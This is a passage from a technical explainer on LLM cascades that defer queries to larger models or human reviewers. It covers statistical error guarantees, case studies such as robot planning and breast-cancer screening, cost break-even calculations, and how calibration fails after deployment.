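The safest approach is to test the error rate of the whole system, including the humans. The designer fixes the thresholds, has humans answer the calibration queries that the cascade defers to them, and counts errors across all stages. With 1,000 calibration queries and delta at 0.1, the system passes the exact binomial test for a 3% limit if it makes at most 22 errors. A system with a true error rate of exactly 3% would pass only about 8% of the time, so the designer should aim for a lower rate.

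### When experts disagree or nobody knows the answer

To count a reviewer's mistakes, the designer needs a reference answer from another source. If the reviewer's own answer is the reference, as in Candès and colleagues' guarantee, the reviewer's error rate is zero by definition.

The reference might be a panel's majority vote, a laboratory test or the patient's later history. None of these is perfect, but the errors add up in a simple way. A final answer can be wrong only if it differs from the reference or if the reference is wrong, so

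true error ≤ disagreement with the reference + error rate of the reference

If a cascade disagrees with a panel on at most 3% of queries and the panel is wrong on 2%, the cascade's true error rate is at most 5%. When two experts disagree on a yes-or-no question, one must be wrong, so if they disagree on 10% of cases, their error rates add up to at least 10%.

Reference answers sometimes vary by as much as the error limit. Candès and colleagues also applied their method to AlphaFold's protein structure predictions, with a limit of 0.36 on the average squared deviation from the laboratory structure. Two laboratory structures of the same protein typically differ by about that much. AlphaFold supplied only 20% of the structures, so the limit allowed an average squared deviation of about 1.8 on those, five times the laboratory difference.

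Some answers are never checked. *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis*, a study of county and township clinics in Yichang, China, reports that only 1.7% of the X-rays flagged by the software belonged to patients with diagnosed tuberculosis. But flagged patients whom doctors hadn't diagnosed got no further tests. Some of them may have had the disease, so the 1.7% is almost certainly an underestimate, according to the study.

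A designer can still get a valid bound by counting every unverified answer as wrong. If 12 of 1,000 calibration answers are known errors and nobody can verify ten others, the error count is 22, which just passes the 3% test above. This approach makes certification impossible when many answers are unverified.

### Three tiers and thresholds that learn

A cascade can also include people without certifying any error rate. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, combine a small model, a large model and a human expert, and adjust the thresholds during use. The main experiments used versions of Llama with 1 and 8 billion parameters.

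1. The small model answers the question. The large model then judges whether the answer is right, and the probability it gives to "yes" rather than "no" becomes the raw confidence score. This costs less than having the large model write its own answer.
2. A logistic regression fitted to 100 labelled examples converts the raw score into an estimated chance of being right. It also gives a standard deviation, which measures how uncertain that estimate is.
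3. If the standard deviation is too large, the question goes to the human. Otherwise, the system returns the small model's answer if its estimated chance of being right is high enough, and asks the large model if not.
4. The system returns the large model's answer unless *its* standard deviation is too large, in which case the human answers.

The last step checks only how precise the estimate is, so the system can return an answer even if its estimated chance of being right is only 40%, as long as that estimate is precise enough.

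The thresholds are chosen to minimise a quantity called system risk:

accepted-error risk + 0.00001 × computing cost + 0.1 × share of questions sent to the human

The formula has no term for human mistakes. It counts each human review as a tenth of a wrong answer, so if we ignore computation, a review is worthwhile when the model's answer has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. This penalty for human review is very low. Under the formula as printed, having the large model write 250 tokens adds 0.1 units of risk, the same as a human review.

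When the human answers, the system treats the answer as correct and uses it to update the thresholds. It gets no feedback on the questions that the models answer, which is a problem for any deployed cascade. Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues study the same situation in *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*. Their system either pays an expert for a label or guesses and gets no feedback. They aim for low regret compared with a system that can ask the expert for free.

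Fanconi and van der Schaar tested their cascade on school science questions (ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge) and medical exam questions (MedQA and MedMCQA). They first measured how much accuracy the two-model part gained per unit of extra cost, compared with replacing the small model with the large one.

| Data set | Change in accuracy gained per unit of cost | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | +118% | 16 |
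| ARC-Challenge | +38% | 14 |
| MedQA | +6% | 10 |
| MedMCQA | −4% | 9 |

The cascade was clearly more cost-effective on the science questions but showed no measurable gain on the medical ones, where errors matter most. It showed no clear gain on any of the four data sets when the small model judged its own answers.

The cascade with a human as its last stage, whose thresholds were updated over 1,000 questions, had lower total system risk than either model alone with the same option to defer to the human. This was true on every data set except MedQA, where the result was unclear. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-Effective Human–AI Decision-Making*, the version presented at NeurIPS in 2025, adds the MMLU exam questions and reports better results than single models "in most cases".

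The formula printed for the updates casts some doubt on this result. It replaces accepted-error risk with 1 minus the share of questions that the models answer correctly. This counts every question sent to the human as an error, then adds the 0.1 penalty for asking. Each question sent to the human thus adds 1.1 to the total, while an answer that is certain to be wrong adds 1, so a system trained to minimise the formula would learn never to ask. The experiments may have used a different formula.

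The method does not guarantee an error rate, and Fanconi and van der Schaar leave theoretical guarantees to future work. An operator could add a guarantee by freezing the thresholds and testing the whole system on fresh queries, but would have to repeat the test after each update. Hou, Park and colleagues propose a similar three-tier cascade for telecommunications questions. They minimise the average processing cost while aiming to guarantee that the automated answers are aligned.

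### A guarantee over several steps

A robot clearing a table makes a series of decisions, and a mistake in any one can spoil the task. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) presents KnowNo, a system that limits the chance of failure over the whole task.

At each step, a language model proposes four possible actions, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability, and the options with probabilities above a calibrated cutoff form a prediction set. If the set contains one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person, who picks the right option from the set or stops the robot if the right option isn't there.

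For a single step, the robot fails only if the set lacks the right option, and conformal prediction limits how often this happens. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole tasks, since dividing a 15% error budget among five steps would leave only 3% for each. A task's score is the lowest probability that the model gave to the right option at any step. If those probabilities are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.7, the score is 0.3, and any cutoff up to 0.3 keeps the right option in all three sets. The designer chooses a cutoff that enough tasks score at or above, then uses it at every step.

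Later steps depend on what the robot did earlier, so the steps aren't exchangeable, but the proof only needs the tasks to be independent draws from the same population. In the calibration tasks, each step follows only correct steps. A robot in use follows the same kind of path until the first set that lacks the right option, when the task counts as a failure.

Ren and colleagues give a guarantee that holds with 99% probability (δ = 0.01). With 400 calibration tasks, guaranteeing 85% success at that confidence requires calibrating to a miss rate of about 11% instead of 15%.

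The table shows results with real robots. In the food-sorting task, the robot made several decisions based on a simulated person's preferences. In the kitchen tasks, it made one decision after an ambiguous instruction.

| Experiment | Promised success | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food sorting, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of tasks |
| Food sorting, no help | none | 41% | 38% | never |
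| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, no help | none | 62% | 51% | never |

The plans met the targets, although with 50 food-sorting trials the standard error is about 6 percentage points. In the kitchen, the robot completed only 76% of tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. The guarantee doesn't cover such failures.

KnowNo reached the same planning success as a method that relies on the model's stated probabilities, and asked for help less often. The other method needed help with 72% of food-sorting steps and 81% of kitchen tasks. With GPT-3.5, a weaker planner, KnowNo kept its success rate in the kitchen tasks by asking for help 86% of the time.

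The guarantee also assumes that the person always answers correctly, which Ren and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Human mistakes lower the guaranteed success rate by at most the average number of wrong answers per task. If the robot asks two questions per task and the person gets 3% of them wrong, the guaranteed rate falls by up to 6 percentage points.

### Deferral in breast cancer screening

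Medical screening has long records of doctors' decisions and patients' outcomes, so researchers can measure how well both the human and the machine perform. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues used such records to test a system called CoDoC in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022), a version of which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023.

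CoDoC works with an existing diagnostic AI and uses only the AI's confidence score for each scan. From past cases, it estimates how often the AI and the clinicians are right at each score, separately for patients with and without the disease. It then defers to clinicians at the scores where they do better, which is a version of the optimal deferral rule. Because the training data had only 243 cancers, it smooths these estimates to avoid fitting chance patterns.

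The main test used mammograms of 25,856 women at two English screening centres. Biopsies over the next 39 months confirmed cancer in 414 of them. In the UK, two readers examine each mammogram, and a third opinion may settle disagreements. When CoDoC deferred a scan, the researchers used the decision the clinicians had recorded at the time, so they measured human accuracy on those particular scans.

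The table converts the reported rates into approximate numbers of women.

| Workflow | Cancers missed | False alarms | Errors as a share of all women |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 154 | 1,830 | 7.7% |
| AI alone | 145 | 1,550 | 6.6% |
| Double reading | 134 | 990 | 4.4% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for fewer false alarms | 131 | 790 | 3.6% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set to find more cancers | 120 | 1,250 | 5.3% |
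| CoDoC with first reader, set for fewer false alarms | 147 | 890 | 4.0% |
| Recall nobody | 414 | 0 | 1.6% |

The last row is a hypothetical system that never recalls anyone. It would have the lowest system error, because cancer is rare, but it would miss every cancer. A bound on system error is therefore useless here, and the designer needs separate limits on missed cancers and false alarms.

When CoDoC deferred to double reading, it could match the clinicians' detection rate with about 20% fewer false alarms. Google DeepMind (2023) and the study's abstract report a 25% reduction, but the reported rates don't support that figure. CoDoC also cut human readings by 1.4 per case, or 66%. The other setting found 14 more cancers but caused about 250 more false alarms.

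Dvijotham and colleagues describe specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) as "non-inferior" in that setting. Their test allowed specificity to drop by up to 5 percentage points, which would mean about 1,270 extra false alarms. Double reading produced fewer false alarms than that in total.

The version with one reader used only 0.15 human readings per case. Dvijotham and colleagues say it was more accurate than double reading, but it missed 13 more cancers while raising about 100 fewer false alarms. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm.

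CoDoC has significance tests but no certified error rate. The test data could be used to certify one, since the researchers used them only for the final evaluation. For the setting with fewer false alarms, an exact binomial test with delta = 0.1 would give an upper bound of about 35% on the share of cancers missed.

The gains varied in other settings. In tuberculosis screening with chest X-rays, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of five commercial AI systems. For the other two, Dvijotham and colleagues found that no deferral rule based on confidence scores could have produced a significant improvement. In one American mammography data set, CoDoC detected 96.7% of cancers, compared with 86.7% for the AI alone, but the test exams included only about 30 cancers, so the difference was three cancers.

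All of these tests replayed old cases, and radiologists may behave differently when they see only the scans that an AI found difficult. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a more recent, prospective study of a different system. Radiologists read only about a third of the exams, and the AI cleared the rest as low-risk. The cancer detection rate rose by 15%, and the share of women recalled for further tests rose by nearly as much.

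These results support the workload savings in CoDoC's tests, since both systems removed about two-thirds of human reading. But the detection rate counts only the cancers that screening found, so it doesn't show how many cancers were among the exams that no radiologist read.

### When reviewers run out of time

A guarantee that relies on human review holds only if the reviews take place. On the media-bias data, Candès and colleagues' method with GPT-4o sent 86% of articles to experts to meet a 5% error limit. A team that can label only half of them needs a better model or a higher limit.

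A workload that human reviewers can handle on average will sometimes exceed their capacity. If a cascade receives 1,000 queries a day and defers each with probability 20%, the average is 200 deferrals a day. A team that can handle 220 will have too many on about one day in 20. Overloads are more common when queries arrive in clusters, as real queries often do, for instance when a new product prompts many unfamiliar questions at once.

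The designer has to decide in advance what happens to the excess queries. They can wait, or the large model can answer them, in which case its mistakes count towards system error. If 20 of every 1,000 queries are excess and the large model gets 30% of them wrong, that adds six errors, or 0.6 percentage points, which is a fifth of a 3% error budget.

Interrupting people also takes time, however short the question. KnowNo keeps its prediction sets small, so a person has fewer options to read, but it still asked at least one question in 92% of food-sorting tasks. Ren and colleagues suggest that future versions could minimise the number of interruptions instead.

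Automation can increase capacity by changing how work is organised. In interviews for *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding*, all the charity MSF's staff at a tuberculosis screening site in Manila said the detection software let them screen more people. It gave results faster than a human reader, and the team could change the order in which people went through the site. The study doesn't measure how many more people they screened, and the staff warned against relying on the software alone for diagnosis.

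### Showing reviewers the model's answer

A reviewer who sees the model's answer may work faster and avoid mistakes they would have made alone. They may also accept a wrong answer that they would otherwise have rejected.

Both effects change the human error rate. Suppose a cascade defers 200 of 1,000 queries to a reviewer, and the model's answers to 60 of those 200 are wrong. Without seeing the model's answers, the reviewer makes 16 mistakes, ten on those 60 queries and six on the other 140. If seeing the answers leads the reviewer to accept five wrong ones they would have corrected, but helps them avoid three of the six mistakes on the other queries, the total rises to 18. The human stage then adds 1.8 percentage points to the cascade's overall error rate instead of 1.6.

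The designer should therefore test the reviewers with the same display they will use in practice. CoDoC sends deferred scans through the normal clinical process without the AI's opinion, so its results apply only if clinics do the same.

The UK screening data give some indication of how an earlier opinion affects a reviewer, because the second reader can see the first reader's decision. The full process missed about 20 fewer cancers and raised about 840 fewer false alarms than the first reader alone. Most of this improvement may come from the extra reading and the arbitration, and the records can't show how often a second reader made a mistake by following the first.

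A designer could separate these effects by showing the model's answer for a random half of the deferred calibration queries and hiding it for the rest. With 200 queries in each half and error rates near 8%, the difference in error rate between the halves would have a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points. That is small enough to detect a large effect, but not the one-point change in the example.

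## How much does a guaranteed cascade save?

A cascade saves money when the small model handles a query alone, but loses money when it defers the query to a larger model, because the operator then pays for both. The total savings depend on how many queries the small model handles alone, and a statistical guarantee usually lowers that number.

### The break-even acceptance rate

Let c₁ be the cost of running the small model on one query, and c₂ the cost of running the large one. Every query goes through the small model, and deferred queries also go through the large model, so

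average cost = c₁ + c₂ × deferral rate

Using the large model for everything costs c₂ per query. If the small model accepts a share p of queries, the deferral rate is 1 − p, and the cascade is cheaper when c₁ + c₂(1 − p) < c₂. This simplifies to

p > c₁/c₂

A cascade saves a fraction p − c₁/c₂ of the large model's cost, where p is the share of queries the small model keeps, and c₁ and c₂ are the small and large models' costs per query. If the large model costs ten times as much as the small one, the small model has to keep more than 10% of queries to save anything. If it keeps 60%, the cascade saves 50%. *Large Language Model Cascades with Mixture of Thoughts Representations for Cost-efficient Reasoning* (2023) adds a term for the cost of deciding whether to defer, for example by asking another model to judge the answer. In a two-model cascade, this cost should be added to c₁ because every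 query incurs it.

Dou and colleagues derive the same break-even condition for Conformal Cascade, which accepts the small model's answer when the prediction set contains only that answer. They price the small model at 1 unit per question and the large one at 2.7, so the cascade saves money only if it accepts more than 37% of the small model's answers. With alpha at 10%, it accepted only 31.3% of the small Llama model's answers on MMLU and cost 2.86 units per question, 6% more than always using the large model. If it had accepted 80%, it would have cost 1.54 units, 43% less than the large model alone.

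The cascade often failed to save money on benchmarks other than MMLU too. The small model kept more than the break-even share of 37% of queries in only 31 of the 72 combinations of model family and benchmark. In 33 it kept none, and the cascade cost 3.70 units. Average acceptance across all 72 was 37.3%, so a firm running all these workloads equally often would have saved almost nothing.

Dou and colleagues suggest measuring acceptance on the calibration data and using the large model alone wherever acceptance is below break-even. Based on their published acceptance rates, this would have cut the average cost across the 72 combinations by about 19%.

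A price ratio of 2.7 is also below the range of 3 to 50 that Dou and colleagues give as usual for commercial pairs. At a ratio of 10, the same 31.3% acceptance rate on MMLU would save 21%.

### When the confidence score needs many samples

Both options in Dou and colleagues' comparison draw 16 answers per question. An operator could call the large model just once, for about 0.17 units, a sixteenth of 2.7. The small model's 16 samples cost about six times as much, so at these prices Conformal Cascade costs more than a single large-model call even if the small model keeps every question. One answer is usually a little less accurate than a vote among 16. Providers may charge less for repeated samples of one prompt, but the discount would have to be very large to close a sixfold gap.

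*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) gives the general condition for saving money. If the small model answers every query k times and keeps a fraction p of them, and the large model answers the rest once each, the cascade saves money only when one large-model answer costs more than k/p small-model answers. With 16 samples and 31.3% acceptance, a large-model answer would have to cost more than 51 times as much as a small-model answer. If the large model also answers each deferred query 16 times, the cascade can't cost less than one large-model call per query unless the small model keeps more than 93.75% of queries.

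Their own cascade had this problem. It used the 1-billion and 12-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3 on 250 GSM8K problems. The small model answered each problem ten times, and the cascade deferred the problem to the large model if the answers had high semantic entropy, meaning that they differed too much in meaning. If price is proportional to parameter count, a small-model answer cost 1 unit and a large-model answer cost 12. At the most accurate setting, the cascade deferred 56% of problems and cost an average of 10 + 0.56 × 12 = 16.7 units per problem, 39% more than always calling the large model.

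Five samples were almost as informative as ten. With five, three settings cost between 9.8 and 11.6 units and got 50.8% to 52.0% of problems right, compared with 48.4% for the large model. But Pishehvar and colleagues picked these settings using the same 250 problems they tested them on, and the gap between 50.8% and 48.4% is six problems, so the lower cost is better supported than the higher accuracy.

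A score computed from the token probabilities of a single answer needs no extra samples, which is why Bouchard tests only scores that come with the answer.

### From list prices to a bill

The ratio of two list prices can differ from the ratio of two bills, because models write answers of different lengths. Here is a worked case with invented prices:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
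| Price per million input tokens | $0.20 | $2.00 |
| Price per million output tokens | $1.00 | $10.00 |
| Average input per query | 1,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
| Average output per query | 800 tokens | 400 tokens |
| Cost per 1,000 queries | $1.00 | $6.00 |

The large model's list price is ten times the small model's, but the small model produces longer outputs, so the large model costs only six times as much per query. The cascade therefore breaks even when the small model keeps 16.7% of queries, rather than the 10% calculated from list prices. If the small model keeps 60%, the cascade costs $1.00 + 0.4 × $6.00 = $3.40 per 1,000 queries, which is 43% less than sending every query to the large model.

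Even that is optimistic, because the large model doesn't cost the same on every query. Suppose it writes 700 tokens on the 40% of queries that the cascade defers and 200 on the rest, which still averages 400. The deferred queries then cost $9.00 per 1,000, and the cascade costs $1.00 + 0.4 × $9.00 = $4.60. The saving falls to 23% because the cascade avoids the large model only on the easy queries, which cost the least. A designer should measure c₂ on deferred queries, not on all queries.

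### What the guarantee adds to the cost

The small model defers more when the error limit is tighter. It also defers more when the calibration set is smaller, because the statistical test then requires a larger safety margin. Each extra percentage point of deferral adds c₂/100 to the average cost.

Suppose a small model's selective error rate, meaning its error rate among the answers it accepts, is 10% times the square of the share it accepts. It errs on 10% of answers if it accepts everything, and on 2.5% if it accepts only the most confident half. The large model costs 10 units and the small one 1. The designer bounds the selective error rate with fixed-sequence testing at delta = 0.1, changing the accepted share in steps of five percentage points and starting at the first step with enough accepted answers to pass. Each calibration set contains the expected number of errors, rounded to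 a whole number.

| Calibration queries | Kept, 5% limit | Cost, 5% limit | Kept, 2% limit | Cost, 2% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 70% | 4.0 | 40% | 7.0 |
| 5,000 | 65% | 4.5 | 35% | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 60% | 5.0 | 20% | 9.0 |
| 500 | 55% | 5.5 | nothing | 11.0 |
| 200 | 25% | 8.5 | nothing | 11.0 |

*Always using the large model costs 10 units.*

With 1,000 labelled queries, guaranteeing an error rate of at most 5% costs 1 unit more per query than it would if the error rate were known exactly, but the cascade still halves the bill. With the same labels and a 2% limit, the cascade saves only 10%. With 500 labels and a 2% limit, the small model can't pass at any threshold, so running it only adds to the cost.

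Dou and colleagues' results follow the same pattern, although their method bounds a different error. On MMLU, with alpha at 5% instead of 10%, the Llama cascade's final prediction sets contained the right answer for all 9,830 questions. As in the earlier cases with no misses, the small model must have accepted almost nothing, so halving the limit raised the cost from 2.86 units to about 3.70. Acceptance apparently also fell to almost nothing on MedMCQA and HellaSwag, from 22.0% and 10.6% at the 10% limit.

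Relaxing the rule for accepting an answer can recover some of the saving. When Dou and colleagues let the small model answer whenever its set held up to three candidates, the cost on MMLU fell from 2.86 to 1.34 units, but accuracy fell by 5.3 points. The guarantee then covers only the set, not the answer returned.

More labels also lower the cost per query, but people have to produce them. In the table, going from 500 to 5,000 calibration queries saves 1 unit per query at the 5% limit. If a unit is a tenth of a cent and a label costs $1, the extra 4,500 labels cost $4,500, which takes 4.5 million queries to recover. A small operator may do better with fewer labels and a wider safety margin.

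### When people are the main expense

With a third stage, the formula gains another term:

average cost = c₁ + c₂ × share reaching the large model + c₃ × share reaching a person

Take the earlier cascade in which 300 of 1,000 queries reach the large model and 100 reach a human. Suppose the small model costs $0.001 per query and the large one $0.01, while a review takes two minutes of a $30-an-hour employee's time, or $1. (All three prices are invented.)

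| Stage | Queries | Cost per query | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 1,000 | $0.001 | $1 |
| Large model | 300 | $0.01 | $3 |
| Human | 100 | $1 | $100 |

The models account for $4 of the $104 total. The cascade saves about 90% compared with sending all 1,000 queries to people, but very little of that saving comes from the small model. Without it, the total would rise only to $110 if the same 100 queries still reached a person.

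In such a cascade, the designer should spend freely on models and labels if that reduces the number of human reviews. A large model priced at $0.10 per query would add $27, and would pay for itself if it answered 28 of the 100 queries that now go to people. If each deferred query costs $1, the 4,500 extra calibration labels that raised acceptance from 55% to 65% also pay for themselves much sooner, after about 45,000 queries instead of 4.5 million.

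The reverse also holds. If a stricter error limit sends another 5% of queries to people, the bill rises by $50, or almost half.

### When passing a query on helps

These formulas include only monetary cost, but a deferral must also improve the answer often enough to justify that cost. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) examines when a threshold on the small model's confidence selects the right queries to defer.

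Such a threshold can fail when the next stage is better at some queries than others, as in the chest X-ray example. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that a threshold on the small model's true probability of being right matches the best rule at every deferral rate if ranking queries by that probability gives the same order as ranking them by the small model's advantage over the large one.

A cascade wastes calls to the large model when the queries with the lowest small-model confidence aren't the ones the large model would improve most. Suppose the small model is 40% likely to be right on query A and 50% on query B, while the large model is 45% likely to be right on A and 90% on B. A confidence threshold defers A first, which raises the chance of a correct answer by 5 percentage points, but deferring B would raise it by 40.

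Jitkrittum and colleagues produced such failures with image classifiers. In one test, the second model was a specialist trained on all the dog photographs in the training set but only 2% or 4% of the others. The confidence threshold sent it pictures of other things, which it classified badly. In a second test, some of the CIFAR-100 categories had random labels. Both models did equally badly on those categories, so deferring those images gained nothing. When both models were generalists, the confidence threshold did about as well as more elaborate rules.

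Their remedy is a small network that predicts from the first model's output whether the second model would correct it. In one experiment, this network did well on its training data but failed to generalise.

Bouchard tested the same idea on language models. When the score came from an embedding of the prompt and response, training it to predict the benefit of deferral instead of the small model's correctness raised the gain from a two-model cascade by 1.3 to 2.7 percentage points on four of five benchmarks. But an untrained score based on token probabilities came within 0.7 points of the best trained score on every benchmark, so for general-purpose language models, confidence seems to be nearly enough to decide when to defer.

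#### Two things a score can predict

Bouchard also derives a formula for how much a score is worth. It uses the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For two models with accuracies a₁ and a₂, the accuracy gained over deferring the same number of queries at random, averaged over all deferral rates, is

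a₁(1 − a₁)(AUROC₁ − ½) − a₂(1 − a₂)(AUROC₂ − ½)

AUROC₁ measures how well the small model's score predicts whether the small model is right. AUROC₂ measures how well the same score predicts whether the *large* model is right, and a higher AUROC₂ makes the cascade less effective.

Suppose the small model answers 70% of queries correctly, the large one answers 85% correctly, and AUROC₁ is 0.8. If the score is unrelated to the large model's errors, AUROC₂ is 0.5 and the average gain is 6.3 points. If AUROC₂ is also 0.8, the gain falls to 2.5 points, because low scores then mark queries that are hard for both models, and the large model gets many of the deferred queries wrong too.

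#### Checks before trusting a score

A score can look good on a benchmark without being useful in a cascade. Pishehvar and colleagues first tested semantic entropy on arithmetic problems they had generated, and it predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.83 and 0.87 in two runs. A rule that only counts the digits and operations in the question reached 0.84 and 0.83 without calling any model. On GSM8K, semantic entropy reached 0.87, while the number of calculation steps in the reference solution reached 0.65. Pishehvar and colleagues recommend always reporting a comparison with question difficulty.

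They also recommend measuring how often the small model is right when the large model is wrong, because this limits how much any deferral rule can improve on the large model's accuracy. The rate was 2.1% on the arithmetic problems and 8.8% on GSM8K. A cascade meant only to save money can still succeed when the rate is low, because it only has to match the large model's accuracy at a lower price.

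Other errors were less visible. One score had an AUROC of about 0.6 on 15 problems but fell to chance on 100. The AUROC also depended on what the score had to predict. On GSM8K it was 0.87 for the small model's errors but 0.73 for queries that only the large model got right, which are the ones worth deferring. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure subjects, both models failed on 72% of a small trial sample, so most deferrals would have produced a second wrong answer.

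Pishehvar and colleagues' GSM8K figures also need caution. Their large model got 48% of these school problems right, while the middle model in Sun and colleagues' cascade got 87%. Pishehvar and colleagues limited every answer to 256 tokens, which may have cut off longer solutions. If so, the comparison is weaker evidence of what either model can do.

### How many models are worth having

A cascade of three or more models has several thresholds, and the designer has to divide the spending among them. Bouchard proves that the best thresholds, apart from any set at an extreme, must all give the same expected gain in accuracy per unit of expected cost. The gain is from deferring a query exactly at the threshold, and the cost is that of all the later calls.

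Suppose deferring a borderline query from the first model costs 2 units and raises the chance of a right answer by 4 percentage points. Deferring one from the second model costs 10 units and raises it by 3 points. Keeping ten borderline queries at the second model saves 100 units and loses 0.3 right answers on average. Those 100 units pay for 50 more deferrals from the first model, which gain 2 right answers on average. The designer should keep shifting money this way until the ratio of accuracy gained to money spent is the same for both models.

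In all 20 comparisons, a search based on this condition came within 0.12 points of an exhaustive search's test accuracy. Methods that set thresholds by error limits alone, such as Cascaded Selective Evaluation, need not satisfy the condition. A designer who wants to meet both the condition and an error limit can choose the thresholds with this search, then test the cascade with those thresholds fixed, as Sun and colleagues do.

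Bouchard then measured how extra models affect a cascade's accuracy. He used eight language models, from Llama 3.1-8B to GPT-4o and MiniMax-M2.7, and five benchmarks covering mathematics, exam questions, trivia, factual recall and programming. He used nine confidence scores, five taken directly from token probabilities and four trained. For each of 500 spending limits, he used half the queries to find the most accurate cascade of up to two, three, four or five models, then measured its accuracy on the other half. He repeated this over 50 random splits.

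The gains of 2.1 to 8.2 points mentioned earlier came from two-model cascades. Allowing more than two models did not improve average accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest improvement was 0.43 points. Some deeper cascades did much worse than the best pair. For example, with one trained score, allowing five models lowered accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, by 4.5 points.

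Overfitting explains part of this, because a search over more models and thresholds finds more combinations that do well by luck. But when Bouchard selected and measured cascades on the same data, where overfitting can't reduce the gain, a third model still added at most 0.9 points at any spending limit. In an earlier version of the paper, cascades forced to use every model in a fixed chain did worse than the best pairs.

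The formula with two AUROCs suggests another reason. Bouchard simulated confidence scores that predicted each model's own correctness with an AUROC of 0.9, compared with 0.63 to 0.80 for the real scores. A third model then added 0.4 to 1.1 points on four of the five benchmarks. The gain disappeared when he kept the AUROC at 0.9 but made the scores depend on how hard a query was for all the models. With the real scores, changing the prices of the intermediate models made little difference.

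Extra stages are an even greater disadvantage in a cascade with a guarantee, because each one uses part of delta or the error budget and is calibrated on fewer queries. Two models, perhaps followed by a person, seem the sensible default. Bouchard's results come from one pool of models and are averaged over spending limits, so a third model may still help at a particular limit or with an unusually good score.

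### Limiting the cost instead of the error

*C3PO* (Valkanas, Pal and colleagues, 2025) offers a guarantee about spending, which an operator with a fixed budget may want. The user chooses a cost limit per query and a probability alpha. The method aims to keep the share of queries that exceed the limit at or below alpha, but it does not bound the error rate.

The method needs no labelled answers. It works as follows:

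1. Run all the models on two separate sets of unlabelled questions.
2. List every combination of thresholds on a coarse grid, with fewer than ten values per model.
3. For each combination, compute what the cascade would have spent on each question in the second set. Keep the combination only if few enough questions exceed the cost limit. With 99 questions and alpha at 10%, at most nine may exceed it.
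4. Among the remaining combinations, choose the one that disagrees least with the largest model on the first set.

Step 3 uses the counting rule of conformal risk control, but it counts queries that exceed the cost limit instead of answers that were accepted and wrong. If the small model has a fixed cost c₁ per query and the large model a fixed cost c₂, a query costs c₁ when the small model answers and c₁ + c₂ when it defers. With a limit between these two amounts, a query exceeds the limit exactly when the small model defers, so the guarantee caps the deferral rate at alpha. If c₁ is 1 unit, c₂ is 10 units and alpha is 10%, the average cost per query is at most 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 units.

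The proof assumes that the thresholds are fixed in advance, but step 3 checks many combinations on the same questions and step 4 chooses among those that pass. With two models, the guarantee still holds because raising the threshold can only increase the number of queries over the limit, so the proof of conformal risk control applies. With several thresholds, a combination that is too expensive can pass by chance.

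In practice the method erred toward caution. Valkanas and colleagues ran it 300 times with different data sets, models and limits, and more than alpha of the test questions exceeded the limit in only one run. They regard this as strong evidence for the guarantee. But the guarantee is an average over calibration draws, so a rule that used its full allowance would exceed alpha in a large share of runs. One run in 300 suggests that the cascades usually stayed well below the allowance, and the researchers acknowledge that the method sometimes leaves part of it unused.

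They also bound how much more often the chosen cascade disagrees with the largest model than the best combination within the budget would. With three models, ten grid values and 150 questions, the bound is 32 percentage points at 95% confidence. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 6,100 questions.

The measured savings can depend on how many times each model answers a question. On MATH-500, a cascade of four Llama models got 62.5% of problems right at $0.0019 per question, while the largest model alone, with 405 billion parameters, got 57% at $0.0053. Each model answered five times. If cost is proportional to the number of answers, a single call to the largest model would cost about $0.0011, less than the cascade, though it would probably be less accurate than a vote among its five answers.

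A cost limit and an error limit can conflict. In the table of calibration sizes, the small model with 500 calibration labels had to defer 45% of queries to meet a 5% error limit. If the operator also allows at most 10% of queries to cost more than a small-model call, no threshold meets both limits. The operator must then relax a limit, find a better small model, or leave some queries unanswered.

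## When does the guarantee fail after deployment?

The guarantees described so far cover future queries that come from the same population as the calibration set and pass through the same frozen cascade. Either condition can stop holding after launch, often with no visible sign, because the cascade may keep accepting about as many answers as before.

### How a valid calibration is lost

The simplest cause of failure is a change in the mix of queries. Suppose 80% of a model's accepted answers are to easy questions, with a 2% error rate, and 20% are to hard ones, with a 12% error rate. The selective error rate is then 4%, which is within a 5% limit. If hard questions grow to 40% of accepted answers, the rate rises to 6%, even though the model and its threshold are the same.

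When a provider updates a model, the scores change. If the new version is more confident without being more accurate, wrong answers that used to score below the threshold now score above it. Changes to the prompt or the sampling settings can have the same effect. In Conformal Cascade, for example, the score depends on how many of 16 samples agree. Lowering the temperature makes the samples less random, so they agree more often even though the model is the same.

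*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt change on small models answering multiple-choice questions and reports that recalibration can restore the guarantee afterward.

Users also adapt to the cascade. If short questions get an instant answer and long ones wait for a human, people may learn to leave out the details that lowered the model's confidence.

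#### An update that changes the next model's queries

Updating an early stage also affects later stages, even if they are unchanged. Suppose a better small model in the earlier cascade of 1,000 queries now accepts 150 that used to go to the large model. Most of these are easy, and the large model would have accepted 130 of them with only two errors.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
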